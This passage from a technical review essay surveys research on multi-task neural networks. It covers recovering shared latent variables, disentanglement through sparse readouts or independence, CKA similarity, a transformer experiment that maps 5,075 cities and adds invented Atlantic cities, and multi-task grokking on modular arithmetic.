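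The theorem's other conditions were also stricter than necessary. Median r² in unseen quadrants stayed at 0.95 with a lopsided noise distribution and was 0.94 when training alternated between flat boundaries and curves on which the product of the two variables is constant. Vafidis and colleagues also correlated the two latent variables during training, then tested the decoder on the whole space. Results remained very good up to a correlation of 0.97 and dropped sharply at 1, when the training data contained only one variable.

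### What the experimenters built in

All these networks found a few shared variables because the experimenters built them into the inputs and tasks. The experimenters generated every input from D numbers and defined every successful set of tasks, at least in part, by simple boundaries in the space of those numbers. Vafidis and colleagues even add the noise within this latent space, before the scrambling. They explain why the order matters by comparing the latent space to a sheet of paper and the scrambled inputs to the same sheet crumpled into a ball. Noise added before crumpling moves a point along the paper, while noise added afterwards can push it off the paper and onto a part of the sheet that was originally far away.

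So these experiments, like the simulation with the two bars, show that a method can find compactness that already exists in the inputs and tasks. They don't show how often the world contains it. Finding it is still a substantial result, because the network received 190 tangled dimensions and no indication that five would be enough. Vafidis and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that the problem factorises, and say that some problems don't factorise or shouldn't be factorised.

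The number of recovered dimensions also rises with the number of tasks until it reaches D. If a world had a hundred latent variables, ten tasks with flat boundaries would require at most ten dimensions and twenty would require at most twenty, and one could not tell from either result that growth stops at a hundred. Vafidis and colleagues similarly write that richer labels give a more fine-grained model of the world. On their account, D depends partly on the tasks, because the variety of tasks determines how much of the world's detail a network can extract.

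An experimenter who doesn't know D can hold tasks back to test whether the growth has ended. If the representation already contains every variable the held-back tasks need, a simple readout should learn each task from few examples. In Johnston and Fusi's ten-task networks, a classifier learning a new random boundary from a small sample did almost as well with the network's representation as with the latent variables themselves. This test covers only new tasks of the same kind, and a new grid task would still need something extra.

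### Variables that seldom matter

In these experiments the latent variables were all about equally important. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, consider latent variables with different variances, again using tasks with random flat boundaries through the centre. A variable that varies little seldom moves a point across a boundary, so it is less informative about the answers.

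They ask which representation would be best for learning a new task from n labelled examples. The learner uses a simple rule: it subtracts the average activity for "no" examples from the average for "yes" examples, and uses the differences as the weights of a linear readout. Wakhloo and colleagues derive a formula for the average error over all tasks, then find the representation that minimises it. The best code gives each independent latent variable its own perpendicular direction. If variable i has variance ωᵢ, the variance along its direction in the code is proportional to

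ωᵢ / (2nωᵢ + πS),

where S is the sum of all the latent variances. When n is small, the second term in the denominator dominates, and the code keeps the variables in their original proportions. When n is large, ωᵢ nearly cancels, and the code gives every variable about the same variance.

Suppose there are 50 variables with variance 1 and 50 with variance 0.01. The formula then gives these values:

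| Labelled examples | Variance of a strong variable in the code, relative to a weak one | Participation ratio of the code |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89 | 51 |
| 100 | 45 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 62 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 93 |

With few examples, the learner can't estimate its weights accurately, and every direction in which activity varies adds some error. A weak variable would add more error than information if it had as much variance in the code as a strong one. With many examples this error shrinks, and it becomes worth representing weak variables with as much variance as strong ones.

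In Wakhloo and colleagues' formula, the variance of a weak variable in the optimal code never reaches zero, although they say informally that the code "only starts paying attention" to the less informative variables once there are enough examples. Even with ten examples, all hundred variables are present, so the exact merging rule would merge no microstates that the full latent description distinguishes. Under a tolerance, however, many microstates that differ only in the weak variables would become equivalent.

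This makes it harder to count shared variables from a network's activity. In the example, the participation ratio rises from 51 to 93 although the world, the tasks and the set of variables in the code all stay the same. Wakhloo and colleagues trained a network on 500 tasks with 40 latent variables and saw a similar rise in the dimension of its nonlinear layers during training. From the activity alone, an observer couldn't tell whether the network was discovering new variables or amplifying weak ones that it already represented.

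Their error formula also accurately predicted how well linear readouts would classify images from recordings of macaque visual cortex, with six latent variables such as an object's size and position. Those recordings come from a single stage of learning, so they can't show whether a brain's code expands as the theory predicts. Wakhloo and colleagues propose recording from animals as they learn decision tasks that depend on several variables, to see whether neural activity follows the most informative variables first and the others later.

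## Tasks that each use few variables: recovering the variables themselves

Johnston and Fusi, like Vafidis and colleagues, trained networks in which a weighted sum of the internal activity could recover each latent variable. That is enough to identify the space that the tasks share, but not the variables themselves, because many different sets of variables describe the same space.

### The mixing problem

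Suppose objects in images differ in size s and brightness b, and each task is to compute some weighted sum of the two. One network has a feature equal to s and a feature equal to b. Another has the features u = s + b and v = s − b. If the task is to compute 3s + 2b, the first network's readout uses the weights 3 and 2, and the second's uses 2.5 and 0.5, because 2.5(s + b) + 0.5(s − b) = 3s + 2b. Every other weighted sum of s and b is also a weighted sum of u and v.

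The same holds for any invertible linear mixture, meaning a set of weighted sums from which further weighted sums can recover the originals. If a matrix L mixes the variables z into Lz, a readout with weights wL⁻¹ on Lz gives the same output as one with weights w on z. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, prove that this carries over to readouts learned from data. If maximum likelihood has a unique solution, it gives the same predictions from the mixed features as from the original ones, however few examples there are. Accuracy on old or new tasks therefore can't reveal which features a network has. The mixed features also have the same cells and linear dimension as the original ones.

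The difference matters when interpreting a feature or intervening on it. Raising u by one could mean a larger object, a brighter one or both. Researchers call a representation disentangled if each feature depends on only one latent variable, and entangled otherwise. Lachapelle and colleagues use a strict version, in which each feature must equal one variable multiplied by a constant. The constants and the order of the features are arbitrary.

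### Counting non-zero weights

The tie can break if many tasks depend on only some of the variables. This table gives the number of non-zero weights a readout needs with each of three versions of the features.

| What the task depends on | Features s, b | Features s + b, s − b | Features s, s + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size only | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Brightness only | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both, in varying proportions | 2 | 2 | 2 |

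The original variables need the fewest weights overall. The half-mixed version in the last column needs more weights only on tasks that depend on brightness alone, so without such tasks we couldn't rule it out by counting weights.

Lachapelle and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They assume m true variables, with each task's label depending on a weighted sum of them (or several such sums, for a task with several classes). Most weights are zero in most tasks. The learner is given m, but not which variables are relevant to which task. It looks for m features and a readout for each task that together fit every task perfectly, where no readout may have more non-zero weights than its task has relevant variables. Under the conditions below, the features must be the true variables, up to order and scale. A second version limits only the average number of non-zero weights across tasks.

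Some of the conditions ensure that the learner finds the right space. The variables must vary enough to fill all m dimensions, the tasks' weights must span those dimensions too, and different readout values must give different label distributions. The remaining two conditions rule out mixtures:

- for every variable, the tasks that don't use it must between them use all the others;
- among tasks that use the same variables, the weights must vary so freely that no fixed combination of them is zero except with probability zero.

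The proof counts the learned features that each task must give a non-zero weight. Fitting the tasks perfectly forces the learned features to be an invertible mixture of the true variables, so each true variable is a weighted sum of learned features. Each learned feature therefore has a list of true variables whose sums include it. A task that uses any variable on the list must give that feature a non-zero weight, since freely varying weights almost never cancel exactly. Because the mixture is invertible, each feature can be paired with a different variable from its own list. Every task then needs at least one feature for each variable it uses, which is already the most features it is allowed.

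Suppose a feature paired with size also has brightness on its list. Some task uses brightness but not size, and it must use this feature in addition to those paired with its own variables, which puts it one weight over the limit. So every list contains a single variable, and every feature is a rescaled copy of one variable.

### Why three tasks are not enough

The requirement that weights vary looks technical, but a few fixed tasks can defeat the method without it. Lachapelle and colleagues give an example with three variables and the tasks z₁ + z₂, z₁ + z₃ and z₂ + z₃. Let a, b and c be mixed features for which

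z₁ = 3a − b − c,  z₂ = −a + b + 3c,  z₃ = a + 3b + c.

The tasks then equal 2a + 2c, 4a + 2b and 4b + 4c. Each needs two features, just as it needed two of the original variables, so counting weights can't show that the features mix the variables. A further task that uses z₁ and z₂ in other proportions would show it. For example, 2z₁ + z₂ equals 5a − b + c, which needs three features but only two variables.

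With only these three tasks, a network could do even better by making each task's answer a feature, which takes one weight per task. This is the least informative kind of sparsity, because the features are just a list of the tasks' answers. The network can no longer do this once there are many more tasks than features.

The theorem assumes infinitely many tasks, but the condition on which variables appear together is easier to meet. If each of m variables is relevant to each task independently with probability p, Lachapelle and colleagues show that the condition fails after T tasks with probability at most

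m(m − 1)(1 − p(1 − p))^T.

For ten variables and p = 0.5, thirty tasks bring this below 2%. Tasks that use one variable in ten on average need about 92 to reach the same level. Very sparse tasks are easy to read but provide little information about which variables can occur without which others.

### Testing it on images

Searching over all patterns of zero weights is impractical, so Lachapelle and colleagues penalise the total size of the weights instead. For each task, an inner step fits a readout with this penalty (the lasso, when the target is a number). An outer step then adjusts the network's features to make the fitted readouts more accurate. The features must keep a fixed scale, since otherwise enlarging them and shrinking every weight would lower the penalty without changing the predictions.

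The kind of penalty matters. Suppose size and brightness are uncorrelated with variance 1, and u and v are rescaled to variance 1 as well. Predicting size then requires a weight of 1 on s, or weights of about 0.71 on both u and v. The absolute weights add up to 1 for s and about 1.41 for u and v, so the lasso penalty is lower for the unmixed features. The squared weights add up to 1 in both cases, so the penalty in ridge regression, which uses squared weights, is the same for both.

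The experiments used 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated images with known latent variables. The target of each task was a randomly weighted sum of a few of these variables, plus noise. All the methods found the right space except under very strong penalties. At some penalty strengths, the lasso version also matched individual features closely to individual variables, even when the variables were strongly correlated.

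How to choose the penalty strength is still an unsolved problem. Lachapelle and colleagues compared strengths by checking the learned features against the true variables, which are available only in experiments like theirs. Held-out accuracy can't replace this check, because a representation that mixes the variables can predict just as well as one that separates them.

### Independence instead of sparsity

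*Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) shows how to recover the latent variables from only as many tasks as there are variables, even when every task uses all of them. The method relies on assuming that the latent variables are statistically independent and requiring the learned features to be independent too.

Requiring features to be independent can rule out mixtures of the variables. Suppose size s and brightness b are each +1 or −1, decided by separate fair coins, and let the mixed features be u = s + b and v = s − b. If u is 2, then s and b are both +1, so v is 0. If u is 0, then v is 2 or −2. Although u and v are uncorrelated, they are not independent, so a learner that requires independent features rejects them.

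This fails for variables with a normal distribution. If s and b are independent, normal and equally spread out, then s + b and s − b are independent as well, and nothing in the data favours either pair. The theorem therefore requires non-Gaussian variables. Its other main assumptions are these:

- a one-to-one function turns the latent variables into the input;
- each label is a weighted sum of the latent variables plus independent noise, or a yes-or-no answer whose probability depends on such a sum;
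- the tasks' weights form an invertible matrix, so no task is redundant.

A learner that minimises its prediction error under the independence constraint then recovers the latent variables up to order and scale. The three tasks for which the sparsity method failed meet the condition on weights, so they would be enough for this method.

Because the function is one-to-one, the latent variables determine every detail of the image, and as many tasks as variables are enough to separate every pair of microstates. The theorem therefore gives coordinates for a description that merges no microstates, which makes it less useful for coarsening. Lachapelle and colleagues allow many images to share the same values of the true variables, so their features can leave out irrelevant detail.

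In practice, Ahuja and colleagues train a network in the ordinary way and then apply linear independent component analysis, which searches for linear combinations that are as independent as possible. They report that this can recover the latent variables even when there are fewer tasks than variables. They also prove a result for a single task, under much stronger assumptions about the variables' distribution and the function that generates the input.

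Lachapelle and colleagues included this two-step approach in their 3D Shapes experiments. It did much worse when the latent variables were strongly correlated or had noise added to them, while the lasso version was robust to both. Correlated variables are common outside the laboratory, since larger objects tend to be heavier and older people tend to have more illnesses. But tasks that each ignore most variables may be rare in some fields. A researcher can't safely assume either uncorrelated variables or tasks that use few variables in general, and has to judge which assumption is closer to the truth for the system being studied.

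### How varied the tasks must be

With limited data, even finding the shared space can be hard if the tasks rarely use part of it. *The Geometry of Multitask Learning* (Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe, 2026) quantifies this difficulty for T tasks with n examples each and inputs with d coordinates. Task t depends on the input x only through a weighted sum βₜ·x, and the learner has to estimate the k-dimensional space spanned by the weight vectors βₜ.

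The variety of the tasks enters through the task covariance,

Σ = (β₁β₁ᵀ + β₂β₂ᵀ + … + β_Tβ_Tᵀ)/T.

Each eigenvalue of this matrix is the average squared strength of the tasks along one direction, and the number of non-zero eigenvalues is k. Let λ be the smallest non-zero one. The error, measured as the sine of the largest angle between the estimated space and the true one, is then of the order of

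√(d/(Tnλ)) + √(d/(Tn²λ²)),

with a maximum of 1. Cai and colleagues prove that, for linear regression and yes-or-no classification under certain conditions, no method can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor. The larger eigenvalues don't appear in it at all.

Consider 100 tasks with weight vectors of length one, each along one of two perpendicular directions. With 50 input coordinates and 1,000 examples per task, and leaving out the unknown constants, the formula gives these values:

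| Tasks along each direction | Smallest non-zero eigenvalue | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 90 and 10 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 99 and 1 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

The linear dimension is two in every row. But in the last row, the main term is √(d/n), about what the lone task's examples would give on their own, so the other 99 tasks barely help locate its direction. Matching the accuracy of the even split would take fifty times as many examples per task.

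Older upper bounds were about ten times larger in the lopsided case. They exceeded 1 there and so guaranteed nothing, which made the problem look worse than it is.

Small differences among the 99 similar tasks also help. If each tilts about six degrees towards or away from the rare direction, with roughly half on each side, together they contribute as much as one task devoted entirely to that direction. The smallest eigenvalue then doubles to about 0.02, and the error falls to 0.19.

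Adding more tasks doesn't correct a biased method of combining them. One approach is to estimate each task's weights separately and then find the directions that the estimates share. But when input coordinates are correlated, the estimation errors are larger in some directions than in others, which can skew the result. Cai and colleagues describe a case in which every task's true weights lie along one axis, with a strength comparable to the noise. If the errors in the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.5, the estimated direction ends up 22.5 degrees from the true one, no matter how many tasks are added. Cai and colleagues correct this by rescaling the estimates so that the average error is the same in all directions, finding the shared space, and then undoing the rescaling.

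Ding, Du and Fang (2026), in *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation*, show that a form of gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, can also learn a shared linear space almost as accurately as possible. The method's error is proportional to dk/(Tn), apart from logarithmic factors, where earlier guarantees for such methods had k² in place of k. But they assume that the strongest and weakest directions differ by at most a constant factor, which excludes cases where one direction becomes ever rarer as tasks are added. They also measure squared error averaged over tasks. In the example with 99 similar tasks, a learner that missed the rare direction completely would have an average squared error of only 0.01 in the tasks' weights. Training on average performance therefore does little to make a network represent a variable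 that one task in a hundred needs.

These rates are only for recovering the space, and any mixture of its variables would score equally well. They also assume that all tasks share the space exactly and that the learner knows k. But k is unknown when the goal is to find how many variables the tasks share, and a direction that few tasks use is easy to mistake for noise.

### Does multi-task training unmix the variables?

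Before these theorems, Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, tested whether multi-task training produces disentangled features without a special penalty. They used three sets of images with known latent variables (dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D) and made ten tasks for each. For each task, a network with random weights turned the latent variables into a single target number. Each task's readout had several layers.

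The multi-task networks typically scored well above both untrained and single-task networks on four standard measures of disentanglement. Networks with one readout for all ten tasks scored lower than those with separate readouts, but still higher than single-task networks.

These tasks were not sparse, and the readouts were flexible enough to undo a mixture, so the sparsity theorem doesn't explain the result. Part of the rise may reflect how much information the networks kept, since a single-task network's features can't match a variable that the network has discarded. Maziarka and colleagues found that images reconstructed from the multi-task features were sharp, while those from single-task features were blurry. They also concede that the multi-task features were less clearly separated than those from methods designed to separate them.

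The table gives the prediction error (lower is better) of readouts trained on features from three kinds of autoencoder and on the true latent variables. The comparison tests whether disentangled features improve performance. Of the three autoencoders, FactorVAE most directly encourages disentanglement.

| Features | dSprites | Shapes3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| True latent variables | 150.2 | 73.0 | 108.6 |
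| Plain autoencoder | 80.1 | 114.9 | 150.2 |
| Variational autoencoder | 63.3 | 132.1 | 194.9 |
| FactorVAE | 91.9 | 118.4 | 151.6 |

The true variables performed best on two datasets and worst on the third, and FactorVAE never beat the plain autoencoder. Maziarka and colleagues called the results inconclusive.

Later work by Lachapelle and colleagues suggests why such a test would be unlikely to show a benefit. In a simulation with linear readouts, they compared disentangled features with mixed ones. Disentanglement clearly helped only when about 5% of the variables were relevant, the readout had a sparsity penalty and there were very few training examples. A sparse readout has fewer weights to learn, which reduces overfitting, but on mixed features the sparsity limit can exclude the correct answer. With u and v as features, for example, no readout with a single non-zero weight can compute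 size. As the number of examples grew, all combinations of features and readout performed about equally well. The 2021 tasks did not meet the first two conditions, because they used all the variables and had no sparsity penalty.

Lachapelle and colleagues also tried sparse readouts on *mini*ImageNet, a set of photographs for testing how well a system learns new categories from at most 25 examples. Accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary readouts up to a sparsity of around 30%, then fell. Different tasks reused many of the same features. But nobody knows the true variables behind these photographs, and sparsity didn't raise accuracy, so the experiment gives little indication of whether the features were unmixed.

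## Seven geometric tasks on one map of cities

The position of a city is easy to look up, unlike the variables behind a photograph. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities. Each city has two coordinates, ten times its longitude and ten times its latitude, which the questions treat as a position on a flat map. The networks are trained on a million questions with answers for each task, in which each city is identified by a random number that gives no clue to its location. They never receive the coordinates.

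| Task | Question | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | `dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769` |
| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? | `triarea(c_1234,c_5678,c_9012)=45823` |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | `angle(c_2345,c_6789,c_0123)=97` |
| Compass | In which of eight directions does one city lie from another? | `compass(c_1234,c_5678)=NE` |
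| Inside | Does a city lie within the outline of several others? | `inside(c_9012;c_3456,…)=FALSE` |
| Perimeter | How long is the boundary of a shape with cities as its corners? | `perimeter(c_4567,c_8901,…)=2856` |
| Crossing | Do the lines joining two pairs of cities cross? | `cross(c_2345,c_6789;c_0123,c_4567)=TRUE` |

Here a city is a microstate, and each task gives it thousands of effects, one for every question that mentions it. A city's distances to three other cities fix its position, provided the three don't lie on a line. The distance task alone therefore puts nearly every city in its own cell, and so does each of the other tasks, given enough questions. One task is enough to bring the number of cells close to its maximum, and two shared variables are enough for all seven tasks. It is not yet known whether training leads networks to store those two variables, and whether every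 task then uses the same stored copy.

### One task at a time

Park first trained separate networks on each task, from three random starting points per task. For each city, Park recorded 256 activity values from the fifth of the network's six layers and plotted them using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activity varies most. In the plots, the cities formed threads for networks trained on distance, a two-dimensional sheet for those trained on angles, and separate clusters for those trained on compass directions.

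Nearly all of these networks contained the map anyway. Park fitted a linear probe to 3,250 cities and tested it on 1,250 others. The probe predicts a coordinate from a weighted sum of the 256 numbers. By the end of training, r² was close to 1 for six of the seven tasks. A network that had given each city an arbitrary internal code would fail this test, because fitting the probe to some cities would not help it predict the positions of others.

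The exception was crossing, where networks trained only on that task stayed near chance and formed no map. The answers contain enough information for a map, since some line usually separates any two cities that are some distance apart and so changes some answer. Park links the failure to the long plateaus where transformers can get stuck during training.

The geometries can differ partly because the distortions of the map that leave the answers unchanged vary from task to task. Stretching the map from east to west changes most distances but not the answer to any inside or crossing question, because straight lines stay straight. A network trained only on inside questions could therefore use a badly stretched map without making mistakes, and the probe would score just as well.

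### Measuring similarity with CKA

To compare networks, Park used centred kernel alignment (CKA). Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a measure of whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. In the city experiments, the calculation starts by subtracting each unit's average activity. For cities i and j, one then multiplies their activities in the first network unit by unit and adds up the products. Call the result K(i,j), and call the corresponding number for the second network L(i,j). Then

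CKA = Σ K(i,j) L(i,j) / √(Σ K(i,j)² × Σ L(i,j)²),

where each sum runs over all pairs of cities. The score is 1 if the two sets of numbers are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

Rotating a representation or enlarging it evenly leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching it in one direction does not. If one network contains an evenly spread map and another contains the same map stretched to twice its width, their CKA is about 0.86, although a probe can decode both maps perfectly.

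Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure that changes when a representation is stretched. They prove that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear mixture gives the same score to all representations with as many independent directions as there are examples. They also point out that scale affects training, because networks learn faster along directions with large variance.

### Agreement between networks with no task in common

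Among the single-task networks, average CKA was as low as 0.48 for some pairs of tasks. Networks trained on distance were the least similar to the others, and even networks trained on the same task from different starting points could differ considerably. For networks trained on two tasks, every average was above 0.84.

Some of this similarity could come from shared tasks, so Park also compared only networks with no task in common, such as one trained on distance and triangle area and another trained on inside and perimeter. Average CKA rose sharply from one task to two, then levelled off at around 0.85 for two and three tasks in layers four to six, though it was still rising in layer three. The levelling off is based on only two points. With seven tasks, there can't be a third point for sets of equal size, because any two sets of four must overlap.

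Crossing became learnable when Park paired it with any other task. Park guesses that the other task builds coordinates, which the network can then use for crossing. A network trained on all seven tasks learned them all, and its PCA plot looked like a world map. PCA receives no coordinates, so here the map was visible without a probe trained to find it.

### What this tests in the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis

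Park relates these results to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argues that large pretrained models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One proposed cause is the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, fewer representations are good enough for N tasks than for a smaller number M, so more general models should have fewer possible solutions.

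If the N tasks include the M tasks, the first half follows almost from logic alone, much as adding policies or functions can only shrink Grimm and colleagues' set of equivalent models. But this gives no reason to expect two networks to agree when their tasks don't overlap. Each might solve its own pair of tasks in a way that is useless for the other pair. Because readouts can undo any invertible mixture, even all seven tasks together leave infinitely many solutions.

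The comparison between networks with disjoint tasks therefore tests a narrower and more interesting claim, that the solutions training actually finds become more alike as the number of tasks grows. The solutions did become more alike in networks of this kind. Park describes this as partial evidence for the hypothesis, since all the networks had the same architecture and type of data.

The number of different training questions rose along with the number of tasks. Every network received 42 million training examples, but a single-task network was trained on one million different questions 42 times, while a two-task network was trained on two million 21 times. Greater variety within a task might also make representations more alike. Training a single-task network on two million different questions would show how much of the rise in similarity comes from that variety.

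Vafidis and colleagues suggest that convergence depends on whether the tasks together span the underlying space, rather than on a network's energy or computing limits. Spanning doesn't seem to be enough here. Distance questions involve both dimensions of the map, as do angle questions, yet networks trained on single tasks often disagreed. This disagreement doesn't contradict Vafidis and colleagues' theorem, which concerns yes-or-no tasks with noisy inputs. But it does suggest that a network can contain all the latent variables without organising most of its activity around them.

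*Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, which uses the same cities and design, supports this reading. It reports that linear maps exist in all the models and that multi-task training enlarges them until they dominate the principal components. Multi-task training would then raise CKA more by amplifying the shared variables than by discovering them, as with the weak variables in Wakhloo and colleagues' theory.

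### Agreement, compactness and the true variables

Two networks can agree without having found the true variables, and both can contain those variables without being compact. The networks' agreement therefore does not show that they found a small set of true variables. In the invented examples below, two networks contain the same two map coordinates, each along its own direction. Each network also has private directions, unrelated to the map and to the other network's activity.

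| Variance along each map direction | Private directions in each network | CKA | Linear dimension of each network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 50, with variance 0.01 each | 0.998 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 2, with variance 1 each | 0.01 | 4 |

A probe recovers the coordinates perfectly in every row, but CKA ranges from almost 0 to 1. CKA depends mainly on the directions with the most variance, because each direction's contribution grows with the square of its variance. In the middle row, the private directions hold a fifth of each network's variance and reduce CKA by only 0.002. Networks can therefore score high and still have a lot of private structure, including a second copy of the map that only one task uses. *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues) cautions against the wide variety of claims researchers have based on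 this measure.

Some direct evidence suggests that these networks were not fully compact. Cities whose number starts with 0 formed their own clusters, although the number has nothing to do with location. Park suspects that the networks use a leading zero to identify a string of digits as a label, because the numerical answers never start with zero. Park left these cities, about a tenth of the total, out of the analysis. Park also rotated the plots of single-task networks and found that the networks differed substantially in directions that the probe ignores.

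The probe scores are good evidence that the networks contain the map's two-dimensional space, but, as with size and brightness, they can't show that its variables are longitude and latitude rather than some other pair. Most of the tasks give no reason to prefer one pair of axes, since rotating the whole map by 30 degrees would change only the compass answers.

### A hundred cities in the Atlantic

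Johnston and Fusi tested their representation on tasks the network had not learned, whereas Park held back microstates. After training a network on all seven tasks, Park added 100 invented cities in the middle of the Atlantic, called Atlantis, and taught the network about them through one task at a time. The extra training used 100,000 questions from that task, each with at least one new city. Park also included 20,000 of the old questions, so that the network wouldn't forget them, and a few hundred questions per task about old cities, to keep every task in use.

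If the network computes its answers to all seven tasks from one stored position per city, one task should be enough to teach it a new city, Atlantis. A thousand or more distances are far more than it needs to determine the city's position, and it can already compute angles, areas and directions from positions. It should then be able to answer every kind of question about Atlantis.

Park scored each task from 0, no improvement on the new cities, to 1, performance as good as on the old ones. For numerical answers the scale is logarithmic, so if the error on new cities starts at 1,000 and the error on old cities is 10, reducing the new-city error to 100 scores 0.5. The results, averaged over four runs, depended heavily on which task was used for training. Training on angles significantly improved performance on all the other tasks, whereas after training on distances the network could use the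 new cities only for distance questions.

The other tasks fell between these extremes. Park had also trained a separate network on each task, and the more similar two tasks' representations were in those networks, the more the new cities tended to carry over from one task to the other. Park finds this puzzling because the separate networks had no part in the seven-task network. If that network has one representation for all tasks, the representation learned from each task alone shouldn't matter.

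Park calls a task divergent if a network that learns it alone forms a representation unlike those formed for the other tasks. In these experiments, the divergent task is distance. To test whether a divergent task does harm or just fails to help, Park taught the new cities through every possible pair of tasks. The two sets of answers never conflict, so Park expected each pair to do as well as the better of its two tasks would alone. Pairs that included distance consistently did worse than that. For example, adding correct distances to perimeter questions left the network worse at using Atlantis than training on the better of those two tasks alone.

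The internal activity showed the same split. Park fitted a probe to 4,000 old cities and used it to locate the new ones. After the model was taught with pairs of tasks such as angle and compass, the probe placed the new cities fairly well. When one of the two tasks was distance, the errors were nearly ten times as large, and the new cities lay off the surface where the old ones formed a map.

### Several stores or a failed update

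The distance result counts against the idea that all the tasks share one set of variables. The network answered distance questions about Atlantis, so it must have stored something about where the new cities were, but the other six tasks couldn't use it. Park proposes that distance training writes to "hidden spaces", directions that neither PCA nor the probe reveals. If the seven-task network already used such directions for distance before Atlantis was added, then its apparently shared map was never the only one, and it stored more than two variables.

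However, the network may have used one map for all its old cities and only failed to add the new ones. Gradient descent only reduces the error, whether or not that puts a new city on the existing map. The network reads a city's name as separate digits, which thousands of other cities share, so it has no separate slot for each city's coordinates. Changing many weights slightly to get the distances right may be easier than moving 100 cities to the right places on the map. Park leans towards this explanation and suggests that the network may use a unified representation to compute answers even though learning bypasses it.

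Park also trained a network with Atlantis included from the beginning, and its cities fit into the map like any others. This rules out the explanation that a group of cities in mid-ocean is inherently hard to represent. The result doesn't distinguish between the two remaining explanations, because that network was trained on all seven kinds of question about Atlantis. It could have learned one shared map, or one map for distance and another for everything else.

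A comparison with perimeter makes the failed update somewhat more plausible. A perimeter is a sum of distances, and enough perimeters determine the individual distances, so the two tasks need the same information about each city. Yet only distance is divergent. The merging rule depends only on which distinctions between cities a task requires, so it can't explain this difference. The cause must be how a transformer learns to compute the answers.

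Intervening on the seven-task network before it learns about Atlantis could distinguish the explanations more directly. An experimenter would shift a city's internal activity along the two map directions, as if the city had moved, and check whether the answers to all seven tasks change to match. Shifts in other directions should change no answers if the tasks use only the map. If those shifts changed only the distance answers, the network would already have a separate store for distance.

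Park describes the findings as correlational and leaves the mechanism open. The claim that divergent tasks do harm is also based on a single divergent task. The pattern held in a network with about four times as many parameters, which makes a simple lack of capacity a less likely explanation, but that network had the same architecture, and a different one might behave differently. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do neural networks learn world models?*, prove that networks biased towards functions of low degree, roughly the simpler ones, can recover the latent variables from multiple tasks, but also find that this recovery is sensitive to architecture.

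## Networks that keep tasks apart

All seven map tasks depend on the same two coordinates, so a network with a separate map for distance would store more than it needs. Other sets of tasks have less in common, and a network can sometimes solve tasks more easily by keeping a separate copy of the same variables for each task. Researchers use several measures to show that a network keeps its tasks apart, but some of them measure something else.

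### Grokking three tasks at once

*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026) reports on small transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 97, where only the remainder after division by 97 counts. The input is a pair of whole numbers x and y from 0 to 96, and the three tasks are x + y, xy and x² + y². Networks trained on problems like these often grok, meaning they memorise the training examples early, fail on unseen ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly get nearly all of them right. With three tasks, grokking took between about 12,000 and 230,000 training steps, depending mostly on weight decay, which keeps the weights small. No network generalised without weight decay.

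The tasks share every layer except the last. The shared layers turn each pair into 128 numbers, and each task has its own output head, which computes 97 weighted sums of those numbers, one per possible answer. Xu compared the heads' weights by their cosine, which is 1 for weights that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine stayed between -0.08 and 0.08 throughout training, and within about 0.01 of zero when there were three tasks. Xu takes this as a sign that the tasks occupy separate subspaces.

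The cosines are weak evidence for that. Each head has 128 × 97 = 12,416 weights, and two unrelated lists of that length typically have a cosine of about 0.009 in absolute value. The heads were also nearly perpendicular before training, so grokking didn't separate them. Perpendicular weights also don't imply that the heads use different variables. A task that needs s + b and one that needs s − b have perpendicular weights, (1, 1) and (1, −1), but both use size and brightness. And if each head used 97 independent directions out of the 128, any two heads would share at least 66.

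Xu's other main measure is the share of variation in attention weights, saved during training, that lies along the first principal component. It was 70–94% with one task, 55–77% with two and 49–65% with three. The falling share means that the weights changed along a less straight path. It doesn't show that the representation gained dimensions as tasks were added, because Xu didn't apply the analysis to the network's activity. Either kind of path could lead to a two-variable representation or a tangled one. In the three-task experiments, networks without weight decay, which only memorised, had a higher share than those that generalised.

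Another measurement of the same path suggests the opposite. Xu rebuilt the trained networks from only the leading components of their weight changes and counted how many components they needed to get above 90% on every task. Two-task networks needed between 5 and 8.3 components on average, depending on weight decay, and three-task networks needed between 4.3 and 6.3. Xu interprets the results in one place as several algorithms overlapping in a few directions, and in another as "geometric separation rather than superposition".

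The tasks have a lot in common. Two numbers with a known sum and product are the roots of a known quadratic equation, so x + y and xy together determine the pair up to order. They divide the 9,409 pairs into 4,753 cells. The third task adds no cells, because x² + y² = (x + y)² − 2xy. A network could therefore compute all three answers from the sum and the product. The order of learning suggests that these networks didn't, at least initially. In all three runs with the strongest weight decay, they generalised on x² + y² before x + y, in one case by 5,700 steps. A network could more directly square each number and add the squares, but finding out which method it uses would require looking at its activity.

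### One task at a time

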